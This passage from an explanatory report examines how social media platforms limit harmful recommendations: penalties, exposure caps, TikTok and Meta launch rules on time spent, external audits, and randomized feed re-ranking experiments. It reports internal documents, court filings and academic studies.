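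Other systems use soft limits, which can be exceeded at a penalty, so that a solution always exists. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes software that tunes ranking weights to increase a measure of sales minus a penalty proportional to the square of any violation. The penalty for a small violation is therefore close to zero. If each unit of violation adds g to the sales measure and the penalty is λv² for a violation of v, the best choice is v = g/(2λ), which is always above zero. With g = 4 and λ = 20, the system would exceed the limit by 0.1. A larger λ would shrink the violation but not eliminate it. To keep harm below 0.25 with a soft penalty, engineers would have to set the limit somewhat lower than 0.25.

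A limit can also become ineffective if engineers keep resetting it to the current level. Ding and colleagues measured their 2% allowance from the ranking in use at the time. If ten launches in a row each used the full allowance, likes would end up 18% lower, even though every launch had passed. Under the same rule for harm, ten increases of 2% would raise harm by 22%. A platform can avoid this by measuring every launch against the same fixed level, but it must then keep its definition of harm and its labelling consistent from year to year.

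## Limits on repeated exposure

A platform can keep average harm within its limit while a small group of users sees most of it. Suppose the platform allows up to 1% of the items people see to be harmful. If 95% of users get feeds with 0.5% harmful items and the other 5% get feeds with 10.5%, the average is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, so the platform meets its limit. If everyone watches 200 videos a day, each person in the larger group sees one harmful video a day, while each person in the smaller group sees 21, and the smaller group accounts for more than half of all harmful views.

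Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study in which Meta researchers compared what teenagers saw with whether Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies. "Eating disorder adjacent" posts, which include those that judge body types or prominently show thighs or buttocks, made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad saw, against 3.3% for the others, according to tech360.tv's *Internal Meta Research Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content*. The average across all 1,149 teenagers in the study was probably near 4.7%, which doesn't match what either group saw.

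The Meta researchers warned that they had found only a correlation and that some of the teenagers may have looked for these posts, according to a Chinese-language report by the journalist 段. Even if all 223 had looked for them, an average would still not have shown how much they saw. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding teenagers' experiences.

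Screening each item would not have helped either, because the posts broke none of Instagram's rules. The same problem came up at the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports that about 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That is over 2,000 posts, or about 11 a day. The coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. A Meta spokesperson called the content "nuanced and complicated" and said that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express them online. The coroner and the spokesperson can both be right, because writing a post may help its author even if seeing 2,000 like it harms someone else.

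### What to count, and over how long

An operator can limit exposure per item, per page, per user or per period. The limits that prevent more of the accumulated harm also require the operator to know more about each person.

| Limit | Example | What the platform must know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per item | No video with over 5% predicted harm | The video | Runs of acceptable videos |
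| Per page | At most one dieting video in ten | The theme of each video on the page | The same theme on page after page |
| Per user | Dieting videos are at most 5% of what each person sees | Everything the person has seen | Large totals among heavy users |
| Per period | At most ten dieting videos per person per week | What the person saw and when, on every device | Harm that builds up over months |

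With the page limit, someone who scrolls through 300 videos can still see 30 about dieting. The 5% limit allows about two a day for a person who watches 50 videos and 30 a day for a person who watches 600. A weekly limit of ten would be the same for both people, but if the count resets on Monday, a person can see ten on Sunday night and ten more the next morning. Counting over the previous seven days prevents this.

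A separate limit for every user is hard to build into an optimization, but a server can enforce one without optimizing. It counts the dieting videos each person has been shown and drops any more once the count reaches the limit. The drawback is that the first videos to come up use up the limit, and they may not be the most useful ones.

Any limit on a theme also depends on a classifier that recognizes the theme, and most of the videos the classifier misses go to the people the limit is meant to protect. Suppose 40 of the 100 videos lined up for someone are about dieting, and the classifier recognizes 32 of them. To hold recognized dieting videos below 5%, the platform keeps three and drops the other 29. The eight it missed also stay, so 11 of the remaining 71 videos, or 15%, are about dieting. For someone with only five dieting videos in the original 100, a classifier with the same miss rate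 would miss one.

### What TikTok and YouTube do

TikTok calls the problem "concentrated content". Its main measure is dispersion, or not showing a series of similar videos on themes that don't break its rules but may become harmful with repetition. The themes in its 2024 risk assessment for the European Union, as Amnesty International quotes it, include dieting, weight loss, sadness, grief, loneliness and hopelessness.

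The 2025 assessment does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) could find only a statement that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Isola was writing after the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's safeguards inadequate, a finding TikTok disputes. The phrase "a series of similar videos" suggests a rule on the sequence of videos, but outsiders cannot tell whether TikTok also counts similar videos across days.

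TikTok rates the risk from this and related kinds of use as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its evidence includes the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion acts on videos that TikTok does not remove, so the number of removals does not show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. A better measure would be the share of teenagers whose last 50 videos included more than five on one listed theme, with and without dispersion.

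YouTube limits repeated recommendations to teenagers of three kinds of videos: those that compare physical features and idealize some types, those that idealize particular body weights or fitness levels, and those that show intimidation or fights without physical contact. YouTube first introduced the limits for teenagers in the United States and later extended them worldwide.

YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens* explains why the company did not simply exclude these videos. Its outside advisers considered them harmless when seen once and thought it healthy for teenagers to explore their interests. But they advised that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after seeing repeated messages about ideal standards. The document gives no number of permitted repeats and no evidence of the effect.

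The limits cover all teenagers, so YouTube needs to know a person's age but not whether they have an eating disorder. But the limits don't protect adults with eating disorders.

### When recommendations change what people want

Repetition may also change what a person wants to watch next. The model by Chee and colleagues, in which a platform never recommends anything harmful but can make people more likely to seek it out elsewhere, describes this loop with a formula:

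u(t + 1) = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)u(t)

Here u(t) is the person's current taste, u₀ is their underlying taste and v is the item they just chose. α sets how strongly an item pulls the person towards it, and β sets how strongly their underlying taste pulls them back. In the full model, tastes and items are lists of numbers, and the formula averages over what the person might choose.

A simplified version of the model represents a person's interest in dieting as one number, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose their underlying and current interest are both 0.2, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, the values the researchers used for harmless items. One dieting video raises current interest to 0.60, and a second raises it to 0.74. With more dieting videos, it levels off at about 0.82. If the second video is instead about something unrelated (v = 0), interest falls to 0.24. In this model, breaking up a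 run of dieting videos therefore reduces the person's interest in the theme as well as their exposure to it.

A policy that ignores how recommendations change tastes recommends whatever the person is most likely to click now. That may be a fairly violent action film, which is allowed but resembles films that are not. Each such recommendation shifts the person's taste towards the forbidden films, so they are more likely to pick one when they look beyond the recommendations. A harm penalty cannot prevent this, because a policy that treats tastes as fixed makes the same recommendations with or without the penalty.

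Chee and colleagues proved that one obvious fix can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy. It finds the best recommendations for the person's current tastes, calculates how those recommendations would change those tastes, and repeats. Each round still treats tastes as fixed when choosing recommendations, so the penalty remains useless. Chee and colleagues' method instead calculates how a small change in the recommendations would affect both the clicks and the tastes that eventually result, then improves the recommendations step by step.

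Their test on real film data with simulated behaviour covered five genres, each with 100 popular films and 100 users from the MovieLens ratings site. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, including profanity. For science fiction, the results were:

| Policy | Chance of a click | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for the loop | 81.2% | 3.7% |
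| Alternates between recommendations and tastes | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Treats tastes as fixed | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Recommends at random | 38.5% | 12.9% |

The paper's headline improvement of 77% is relative to random recommendations. Compared with the policy that treats tastes as fixed, the new method cut harmful choices by about 15% to 31%, depending on the genre, and also got more clicks. It did both by finding films that people would come to like and that were unlike the harmful ones. For fantasy films, however, it performed almost the same as the alternating method.

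These gains depend on the values of α and β, which the researchers chose rather than measured. When they made underlying tastes more stable, the gains shrank because no policy could influence people much. A platform would need to know how much its recommendations influence people before relying on such a method.

### A penalty that grows with vulnerability

Another approach is to give each person their own harm weight. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a re-ranking formula called RankAid for people who may be suicidal:

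score = max(0, relevance − αvρ + βvτ)

Here v is the person's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis). ρ is the item's risk and τ is its potential to comfort, both also between 0 and 1. The weights α and β are not the same as those in the taste formula, and both start at 0.2.

Suppose a bleak film has a relevance of 0.90, a risk of 0.8 and a comfort value of 0.2, and a comedy has a relevance of 0.75, a risk of 0.2 and a comfort value of 0.7. For a stable person, each film's score equals its relevance, so the bleak film ranks first. At full vulnerability, the bleak film scores 0.78 and the comedy 0.85. The comedy ranks first once vulnerability passes about 0.68.

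The researchers had a language model rate the films in a MovieLens dataset for risk and comfort, then simulated a crisis by raising v for every user. Films labelled harmful fell from 9.2% of the top ten to none by v = 0.56. The accuracy score, which measures how well a ranking matches the users' own ratings, fell from 0.220 to 0.162 at that point and to 0.150 at v = 1. The total loss is nearly a third, though the paper calls it slight.

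The drop to zero is less impressive than it looks, because the same language model supplied the risk scores for the penalty and decided which films counted as harmful. The test shows that the formula works as designed, but not that the films were dangerous or that anyone would feel better. RankAid also doesn't account for what a person has already seen, so it gives the tenth bleak film the same penalty as the first.

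The hardest part is estimating v. RankAid leaves this to outside methods, such as software that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in a person's posts or searches. Suppose 2% of users are in crisis, and the software detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it would flag 1,600 who are in crisis, miss another 400, and flag 4,900 who are not in crisis.

A wrongly flagged person gets a more cheerful feed than they wanted, which is a mild harm compared with losing an account. The 400 people who are missed get the ordinary feed, so RankAid would work better alongside a repetition limit for everyone than as a replacement for one. The penalty could also make the estimate less accurate. If the software relies on what people watch, a person whose feed has become comforting may soon look well, and the penalty will fall while they still need it.

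Privacy is a more basic objection. A platform that adjusts feeds to vulnerability has to infer people's mental health, often without their knowledge, and could use the same inference to sell advertising or hold their attention. Amnesty International wants TikTok to stop inferring users' emotional state or wellbeing to personalize their feeds, and to ask people directly what interests them. That would rule out most ways of estimating v. It would also remove much of the personalization that produces long runs of similar videos, though a person in crisis could still ask for such videos. A repetition limit is easier to reconcile with privacy because the platform can count themes without inferring anyone's mental health.

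### Tests with invented teenagers

Outsiders cannot see a platform's counts, so they create accounts, make them behave in a fixed way and record what the feed shows. For Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), researchers set up 40 automated TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds, 20 in the United States and 20 in Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. The accounts ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. Each group of accounts rewatched videos with a different set of terms and hashtags and skipped unrelated videos.

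After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume for accounts without that interest. In a sample of 540 videos the researchers checked by hand, the potentially harmful share rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth.

The feed changed faster when researchers operated the accounts themselves. Amnesty International repeated this test in France in July and August 2025, using three accounts on which researchers rewatched anything about sadness or mental health and skipped the rest.

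| Manual test | Time until the feed changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Under 3 minutes | 57% of videos related to mental health |
| Philippines, 2023 | 12 minutes | 58% potentially harmful |
| Kenya, 2023 | 20 minutes | 72% about mental health struggles |
| France, 2025 | 15–20 minutes | Almost all about mental health, up to half sad or depressive |

TikTok showed videos expressing suicidal thoughts to two of the French accounts within 45 minutes and to all three within three hours. The researchers found no sign that TikTok was breaking up runs of similar videos.

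They then replayed parts of one account's viewing history on ten new accounts and gave two others only harmless videos. After each replay, they waited 30 minutes and collected at least 201 recommendations without watching or skipping any more videos. When rewatched sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, nearly 13% of the recommendations were sad. That share was 16% when rewatched sad videos made up 7.6% of the history. Videos about self-harm had a weaker effect on the recommendations.

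The 4.9% understates how strong the signal was, because the original account skipped everything unrelated to sadness or mental health. A feed that simply followed the account's apparent preferences would therefore also show more than 4.9%. But these tests measured only one response to a fixed history, whereas in the manual tests each new recommendation could lead to another rewatch, which may partly explain why the manual feeds became so much darker.

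TikTok rejected the 2025 method, saying it produced a predetermined outcome, according to Particle News' *Amnesty France files DSA complaint*. Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026) reports that the company has repeatedly disputed such findings and pointed to its content rules and user tools.

A repetition limit is meant for people who keep watching one theme, so if TikTok's limit were strict, it would have interrupted these runs. The objection is right that few teenagers rewatch every sad video and skip everything else, so the tests cannot measure how many real users end up with such a feed. Amnesty does not claim that the accounts were fully representative.

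A smaller test of Instagram raises similar doubts about Meta's protections. Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* reports that Instagram recommended content about body image and disordered eating to four of five new Teen Accounts over two weeks, even though the default filter for sensitive content was on. Five accounts are too few to estimate how common this is.

None of these audits can show what the feeds would have looked like without the safeguards, so dispersion may have made them somewhat less bleak. TikTok could find out by switching dispersion off on test accounts and replaying the same viewing histories, which would expose no real teenagers.

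## Launch rules: whether safety or engagement gives way

A limit on repeated videos has to pass a company's launch process before it can protect users. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok was drawing users into long runs of videos about depression and dieting. TikTok worked on a fix but capped how much the fix could reduce viewing time, according to *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that American school districts filed against TikTok, Meta, Snap and YouTube. The size of the cap is redacted. The districts also quote an internal proposal to add "some diversity" to feeds, "but not too much, otherwise users will leave".

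### How a launch review works

A team proposes a change, runs an A/B test and brings the results to a review. Some metrics are goals, which the change should improve. Others are guardrails, each with an allowance for how much worse it may get. Here is an invented example:

| Metric | Role | Rule | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares per user | Goal | Must rise | +0.8% |
| Time spent | Guardrail | May fall by 0.5% | −0.2% |
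| Harmful views | Guardrail | May rise by 0.2% | +0.1%, give or take 0.5% |

The last row is hard to judge because the true change could be anything from a 0.4% fall to a 0.6% rise. It passes if reviewers block only changes that clearly exceed the allowance, but fails if they require clear evidence that harm is within it. Under the first standard, noisier measurement makes a change that exceeds the allowance more likely to pass. With this much noise, a change that raised harm by 0.6%, three times the allowance, would pass about two times in three.

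Measurements of harm are usually noisier than measurements of engagement. At a prevalence of 0.1%, detecting a 0.2% relative change would take nearly four billion labelled views in each group. An allowance this small is therefore practical only for something software can count, such as views that a harm classifier flags. Time spent needs no labelling. A Meta employee quoted by the districts complained that survey measures were at a disadvantage to behavioural ones such as sessions.

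### Which metric is the limit

Suppose a company is considering four ways to reduce teenagers' late-night use, with these invented effects:

| Tool | Time spent | Late-night use |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that teenagers can turn on | 0% | −1% |
| Automatic reminder that one tap dismisses | −2% | −6% |
| Automatic reminder that requires a passcode to continue | −5% | −15% |
| App that closes from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | −12% | −70% |

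If the company wants to reduce late-night use as much as possible while losing no more than 5% of time spent, it picks the passcode. If it wants to at least halve late-night use while losing as little time spent as possible, it closes the app at night. If it accepts no loss of time spent, it can only choose the optional reminder.

A company could end up with any of these tools by limiting either metric, depending on the number it sets. The choice of metric matters more when conditions change. Suppose teenagers come to like the app more, and the passcode starts to reduce time spent by 7%. A company with a 5% limit on lost time then has to switch to the weaker reminder, just as late-night use is growing. A company that limits late-night use instead has to keep or strengthen its protection and accept the lost time.

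### TikTok's 5% rule

The evidence for TikTok's rule comes from its opponents in court. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024), quoted by Chapman and Steinberg, TikTok's head of research and development accepts a drop of up to 5% in time spent from screen-time tools for groups such as minors and excessive users. *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis* (2025), by a paediatrician serving as an expert for the plaintiffs, reproduces an internal TikTok page with the same maximum. The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges that TikTok strictly limits any change that could reduce time spent, including safety changes.

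Teenagers at the 90th percentile of use spent about 242 minutes a day on TikTok. A 5% cut would reduce that by 12 minutes, to 230. Some people could cut back much more, because the rule applies to a group's average, but the rule still prevents strong measures.

In December 2022 TikTok staff discussed a hard daily cap for minors of 60, 90 or 120 minutes. Even the 120-minute cap would cut use by at least 122 minutes a day for each teenager in the top tenth. That alone would lower the average for all teenagers by 12 minutes, more than a tenth of their weekday average of 93 to 107 minutes. One estimate in the staff chat was a 3.8% loss, apparently of all users' time. A hard cap could therefore stay within a 5% limit on lost time for the whole platform but exceed that limit for teenagers.

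TikTok instead introduced a prompt that asks teenagers for a passcode if they want to continue after 60 minutes. According to Christakis, TikTok preset the code to 1234 because people who chose their own sometimes forgot it and got locked out. Douyin, the Chinese app owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has breaks that users cannot skip, according to the school districts' brief.

In a test, the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to about 107 minutes a day, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). That is a fall of 1.4%, so TikTok could have made the tool considerably stronger without exceeding a 5% limit. The Kentucky complaint, which WKYU (2024) quotes, alleges that TikTok did not revisit the design.

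A limit on how much a tool may reduce time spent on the app doesn't require the tool to achieve anything. According to the complaint, as reported in KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, TikTok had separate success measures for the prompts. The first was public trust through media coverage, and none was reducing teenagers' screen time. One project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent".

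The accounts of the limit differ. KSL reports that TikTok planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. Christakis describes an estimate that revamped tools would cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, roughly a tenth of the average. The question in the document was whether an effect of that size was "acceptable". These figures may refer to different versions or dates. They support the claim that TikTok limited how much its safety tools could reduce use, but they don't show that the limit was always 5% or that it ever stopped a launch.

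### Reminders, notifications and like counts

Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, launched in 2021, suggests that people leave the app after a set time. The team wanted to test turning it on by default for new teenage users. According to the school districts, managers refused because they saw this as a "one-way door" that Meta could not easily reverse, since withdrawing a safety feature would look bad. The concern is understandable, but it makes protections harder to test than ordinary ranking changes, which a company can reverse without anyone noticing.

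Meta launched the reminder as an option that people had to turn on. It expected the reminder to have no effect on time spent or revenue. Since the tool was meant to get people to leave the app, this was close to expecting it not to work. Meta also forecast that fewer than 1% of teenagers would use it. The team's adoption target for the first half of 2022 fell from 0.6% of teenagers to 0.25%, and actual adoption reached 0.18%, according to a former Meta data scientist's testimony that Christakis cites.

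Notifications raise the same conflict, because they bring people back to the app. According to a plaintiffs' expert cited by Chapman and Steinberg, an internal Instagram presentation reported that 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with a notification. Instagram launched Quiet Mode, which mutes notifications, as an optional setting in 2023, six years after staff first proposed something similar. A former employee testified that concern about growth and usage had led to a less protective version.

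The districts also allege that TikTok considered turning off notifications during school hours by default, but decided against it after its analysts predicted a fall in daily users. Since 2023, TikTok has restricted notifications after 9 p.m. for users aged 13 to 15 and after 10 p.m. for those aged 16 and 17.

Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts. This made people compare themselves with others less often, but it reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Meta put the feature aside in 2020 and released it the next year as an optional setting. Some safety staff complained that the company's standard for wellbeing improvements was too high to meet. But Mark Zuckerberg had written that he was unconvinced a full launch would be positive, so these losses may not have been the only reason Meta decided against one.

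### What adoption rates can show

In answers to the plaintiffs' written questions, the companies reported how many people used their tools. Christakis lists these rates, among others:

| Tool | Setting | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok screen-time breaks | Optional | 1.4–1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders | Optional | 0.7–1.8% |
| TikTok daily limit | On by default for under-18s | 77–91% |
| Instagram Take a Break | Optional | 0.45% |
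| Instagram Quiet Mode | Optional, with night-time prompts for teenagers | 13.5% |

Defaults clearly make a large difference, but the rates need careful reading. The districts say 0.26% of Instagram users use Quiet Mode, about a fiftieth of the rate in the table. The two figures may cover different groups, since Instagram prompts teenagers to turn the mode on at night.

Christakis's Instagram table also gives rates as fractions, and Chapman and Steinberg appear to have misread some of them. They report that 0.029% of users tapped "Not Interested", but the table's entry is 0.029, or 2.9%. The entry for hidden like counts is 0.0348, and the districts give the same rate as 3.48%, which supports reading the entries as fractions. If so, the "Not Interested" rate is about a hundred times what Chapman and Steinberg report, though most users still did not tap it.

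Even an accurate adoption rate doesn't measure whether a tool changes behavior, because people can have it turned on and ignore it. TikTok's daily limit was on for most teenagers, yet in the company's test its prompts reduced average use by only a minute and a half. In another internal TikTok study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that urged them to take a break.

A rarely used tool could still help the few who choose it. If the 1.5% of people who turned on TikTok's break reminders each cut their use by 40 minutes a day, the overall average would fall by only 0.6 minutes. But comparing them with everyone else would not isolate the tool's effect, because they probably already want to cut down. A company can avoid this problem by turning the tool on by default for a random group and comparing the whole group, including people who turn it off, with a control group.

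YouTube had the logs to check whether people stopped watching after a reminder. Christakis reports that it instead tracked how many people received reminders or checked their viewing time.

### Small regressions that add up

Meta also limited how much a change to its ranking algorithm could worsen safety. According to technical documentation cited in the school districts' brief, the limit was 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for the general population. Meta's expert witness conceded it was "intuitively plausible" that this protected teenagers less than it should.

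The difference may have a statistical reason. Estimates for a smaller group are noisier, and if teenagers are about a sixth of the people in a test, the margin of error for them is about 2.4 times as wide. A team that wanted to avoid false alarms might have given them a wider allowance. The districts don't report Meta's reason, but whatever it was, a change could do more than twice as much measured damage to teenagers' safety and still pass.

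Both allowances are small, but like Kuaishou's 2% allowance, they can compound if each review uses the latest level as its baseline. If 200 launches each used the full allowance, harm would rise by 22% for the general population (1.001²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.22) and by 62% for teenagers (1.0024²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.62). If only half the launches used the full allowance and the rest had no effect, the rises would be about 11% and 27%.

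The documents do not say whether the allowances accumulate, how many launches used them or which measure of safety they applied to. Some launches presumably improved safety, but one internal Meta document warned that optimizing Facebook's feed for visits and engagement had often spread harmful content further, and that such problems "can compound over time". A company can prevent this buildup by setting one allowance for all of a year's launches, so that each launch that uses part of it leaves less for the rest.

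### What the companies say in reply

TikTok said that Kentucky had picked misleading quotations and used outdated documents out of context, KSL reports. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of ignoring social media's benefits for teenagers, such as a sense of belonging, and argues that research shows no population-level effect on adolescent mental health. Meta is replying to the broader lawsuits, and even if it is right, its reply doesn't explain why it gave teenagers a looser safety allowance.

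The objection about selection is stronger. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that the released documents largely support the plaintiffs' arguments, that many of the statistics are undated, and that the defendants have not had a full chance to present their own evidence. The first school-district case ended in settlements in May 2026, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Motley Rice, so no jury weighed the districts' account in that case.

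Some of the criticized designs have since changed. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), Meta announced in September 2024 that it would automatically place teenagers in Teen Accounts, which show them a reminder to leave Instagram after 60 minutes a day and mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The plaintiffs say Meta had resisted defaults of this kind.

In June 2026 Meta expanded its default content settings for teenagers worldwide and announced a way to stop certain kinds of content from appearing repeatedly in their feeds, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global* (2026). Meta said nine in ten teenagers had stayed on the default setting. This is another adoption rate and doesn't measure how much less harmful material they saw.

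### Slow harms and holdout groups

If a change raises harm by 0.1% a week as people's habits shift, a two-week test will show a rise of 0.2%, which is within Meta's allowance for teenagers. After a year the rise will be about 5%. Short tests can also make a protection look better than it is, since people may obey a new reminder for a week and then learn to dismiss it.

Companies can look for slow effects with a holdout group, a small random share of users who keep the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. In Facebook's two-year test of a ranking without quality terms, the early result later reversed, which a shorter test could have missed.

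A holdout can also cover many launches at once. In the example of 200 launches, each raises harm by 0.1%, which is almost impossible to detect. Everyone else would have 22% more harm than a group that received none of the launches, and detecting a gap that large takes almost 50,000 times less data than detecting a 0.1% gap. The comparison can't show which launches were responsible, but it can give a company reason to stop and look for them.

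A holdout requires engineers to keep old versions running. People in the holdout also don't get any protections launched in the meantime, which is hard to justify when they are teenagers. And comparing the two groups underestimates harm that reaches both. If a new ranking encourages creators to make more extreme videos, for example, people on the old version will see some of those videos too.

According to Christakis, TikTok planned a holdout test comparing users who had its screen-time tools with users who didn't. The stated purpose was to measure the tools' effect on long-term retention, meaning whether people kept using the app. The same comparison could have shown whether teenagers with the tools were still spending less time on TikTok at night several months later.

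## Randomized experiments on feeds re-ranked to reduce harm

Platforms rarely publish results from their holdout groups, so academics have begun re-ranking feeds themselves. Most of their experiments concern political hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether hostile posts increase affective polarization, meaning dislike of people who support the other party. The researchers ran it on X in the summer of 2024, without the company's help.

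### Lowering hostile posts on X

Each participant installed a browser extension. When they opened X, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. The server then sent back the new order for the browser to display. This added about three seconds when the feed first opened, but the delay was the same for the control groups. Extensions can also insert posts, rewrite them or change the displayed number of likes, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method.

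Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel. In one, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, they showed the treatment group extra hostile posts that matched each person's politics. Both experiments left the feeds unchanged for three days, then used the new rankings for seven.

Hostile posts had made up about 11% of what people saw. Demoting them cut exposure by 91% compared with the control group, and participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. People who were shown extra hostile posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The 2.1-degree estimate has a margin of error of almost 2 degrees, so an estimate much below 2 would not have been statistically significant. Small studies that find significant effects tend to overstate them. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite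 directions, as expected, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but this is weak evidence that demotion has little effect on it. The treatment group liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. If those differences are real, demotion cut likes by about a sixth and reposts by more than a third, which no platform would consider small. The final version of the study, published in *Science* in 2025, did find that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

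### Five ranking rules over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Its 9,386 participants used these sites on desktop computers between September 2024 and February 2025, which included the US presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else saw feeds re-ranked by one of five rules.

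| Rule | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, but lowers insults, identity attacks and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
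| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds stories from 95 credible, politically varied outlets | −0.044 standard deviations |

The first two rules come close to a direct test of a harm penalty. Both score posts on their constructive qualities, and the second also subtracts a score for hostile qualities. Only the second produced a statistically significant reduction in polarization, but the difference between the two rules was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the penalty caused the reduction.

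Across all five rules, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the earlier result on X. But part of the narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 points. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

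The rules also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Two of them, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, accounted for most of the decline. Both showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, possibly in place of posts they valued.

Daily time spent fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best one even for its own business. That is plausible, but people may have spent more time on X because they had to scroll further to find what they wanted, not because they liked the new feed better.

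### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

In Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues' *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), a harm penalty seems to have harmed the users it was supposed to help. The study's extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. A post counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that more than a third of human raters would call it toxic.

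Among 664 desktop users, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the treatment group compared with the controls. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Disruption to the feed is an unlikely cause, because hiding a similar number of posts at random had no effect on mental health. Symptoms were still elevated in a follow-up survey six weeks later.

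Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest change among the possible explanations the researchers tested. Mental health also suffered more among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and the harm was almost absent among people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics rather than friendships. An angry post by a friend is unpleasant, but the reader also learns from it what the friend cares about. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labeling toxic posts with warnings instead of hiding them, and moderating friends more lightly than influencers.

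This is one fairly small study, and its result conflicts with that of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which found no effect on well-being. But the interventions differed. Most of the Challenge's rules added or reordered posts, and people who scroll far enough can still find a post that was only moved down. Until someone repeats the experiment, a platform that hides more toxic content should at least measure loneliness and mental health as well as exposure.

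### Changing what the ranking aims for

Milli and colleagues simulated their ranking based on users' stated wishes but did not test it on live feeds. Because people rated the tweets in random order, the study can show how they react to individual tweets, but not how much the new ranking would reduce engagement.

Readers felt worse about the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations, after seeing tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm than after seeing the newest tweets from accounts they followed. A simulated ranking based on which tweets readers said they wanted contained less hostility, but almost all of the reduction came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. When a reader wanted several tweets equally, ranking those without hostility towards the other party first greatly reduced such hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

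A live test followed on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. One ranked posts for engagement, and another was chronological. Brady and colleagues designed the third to be more representative (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). It demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters and limited how much came from the reader's own political side.

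The more representative feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as they did with the engagement feed. People with the engagement feed judged social norms less accurately and overestimated partisan animosity, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*. But the researchers built the engagement ranking themselves, and one of the study's peer reviewers questioned how closely it would match the rankings of large platforms, so the result may not carry over to Facebook or X.

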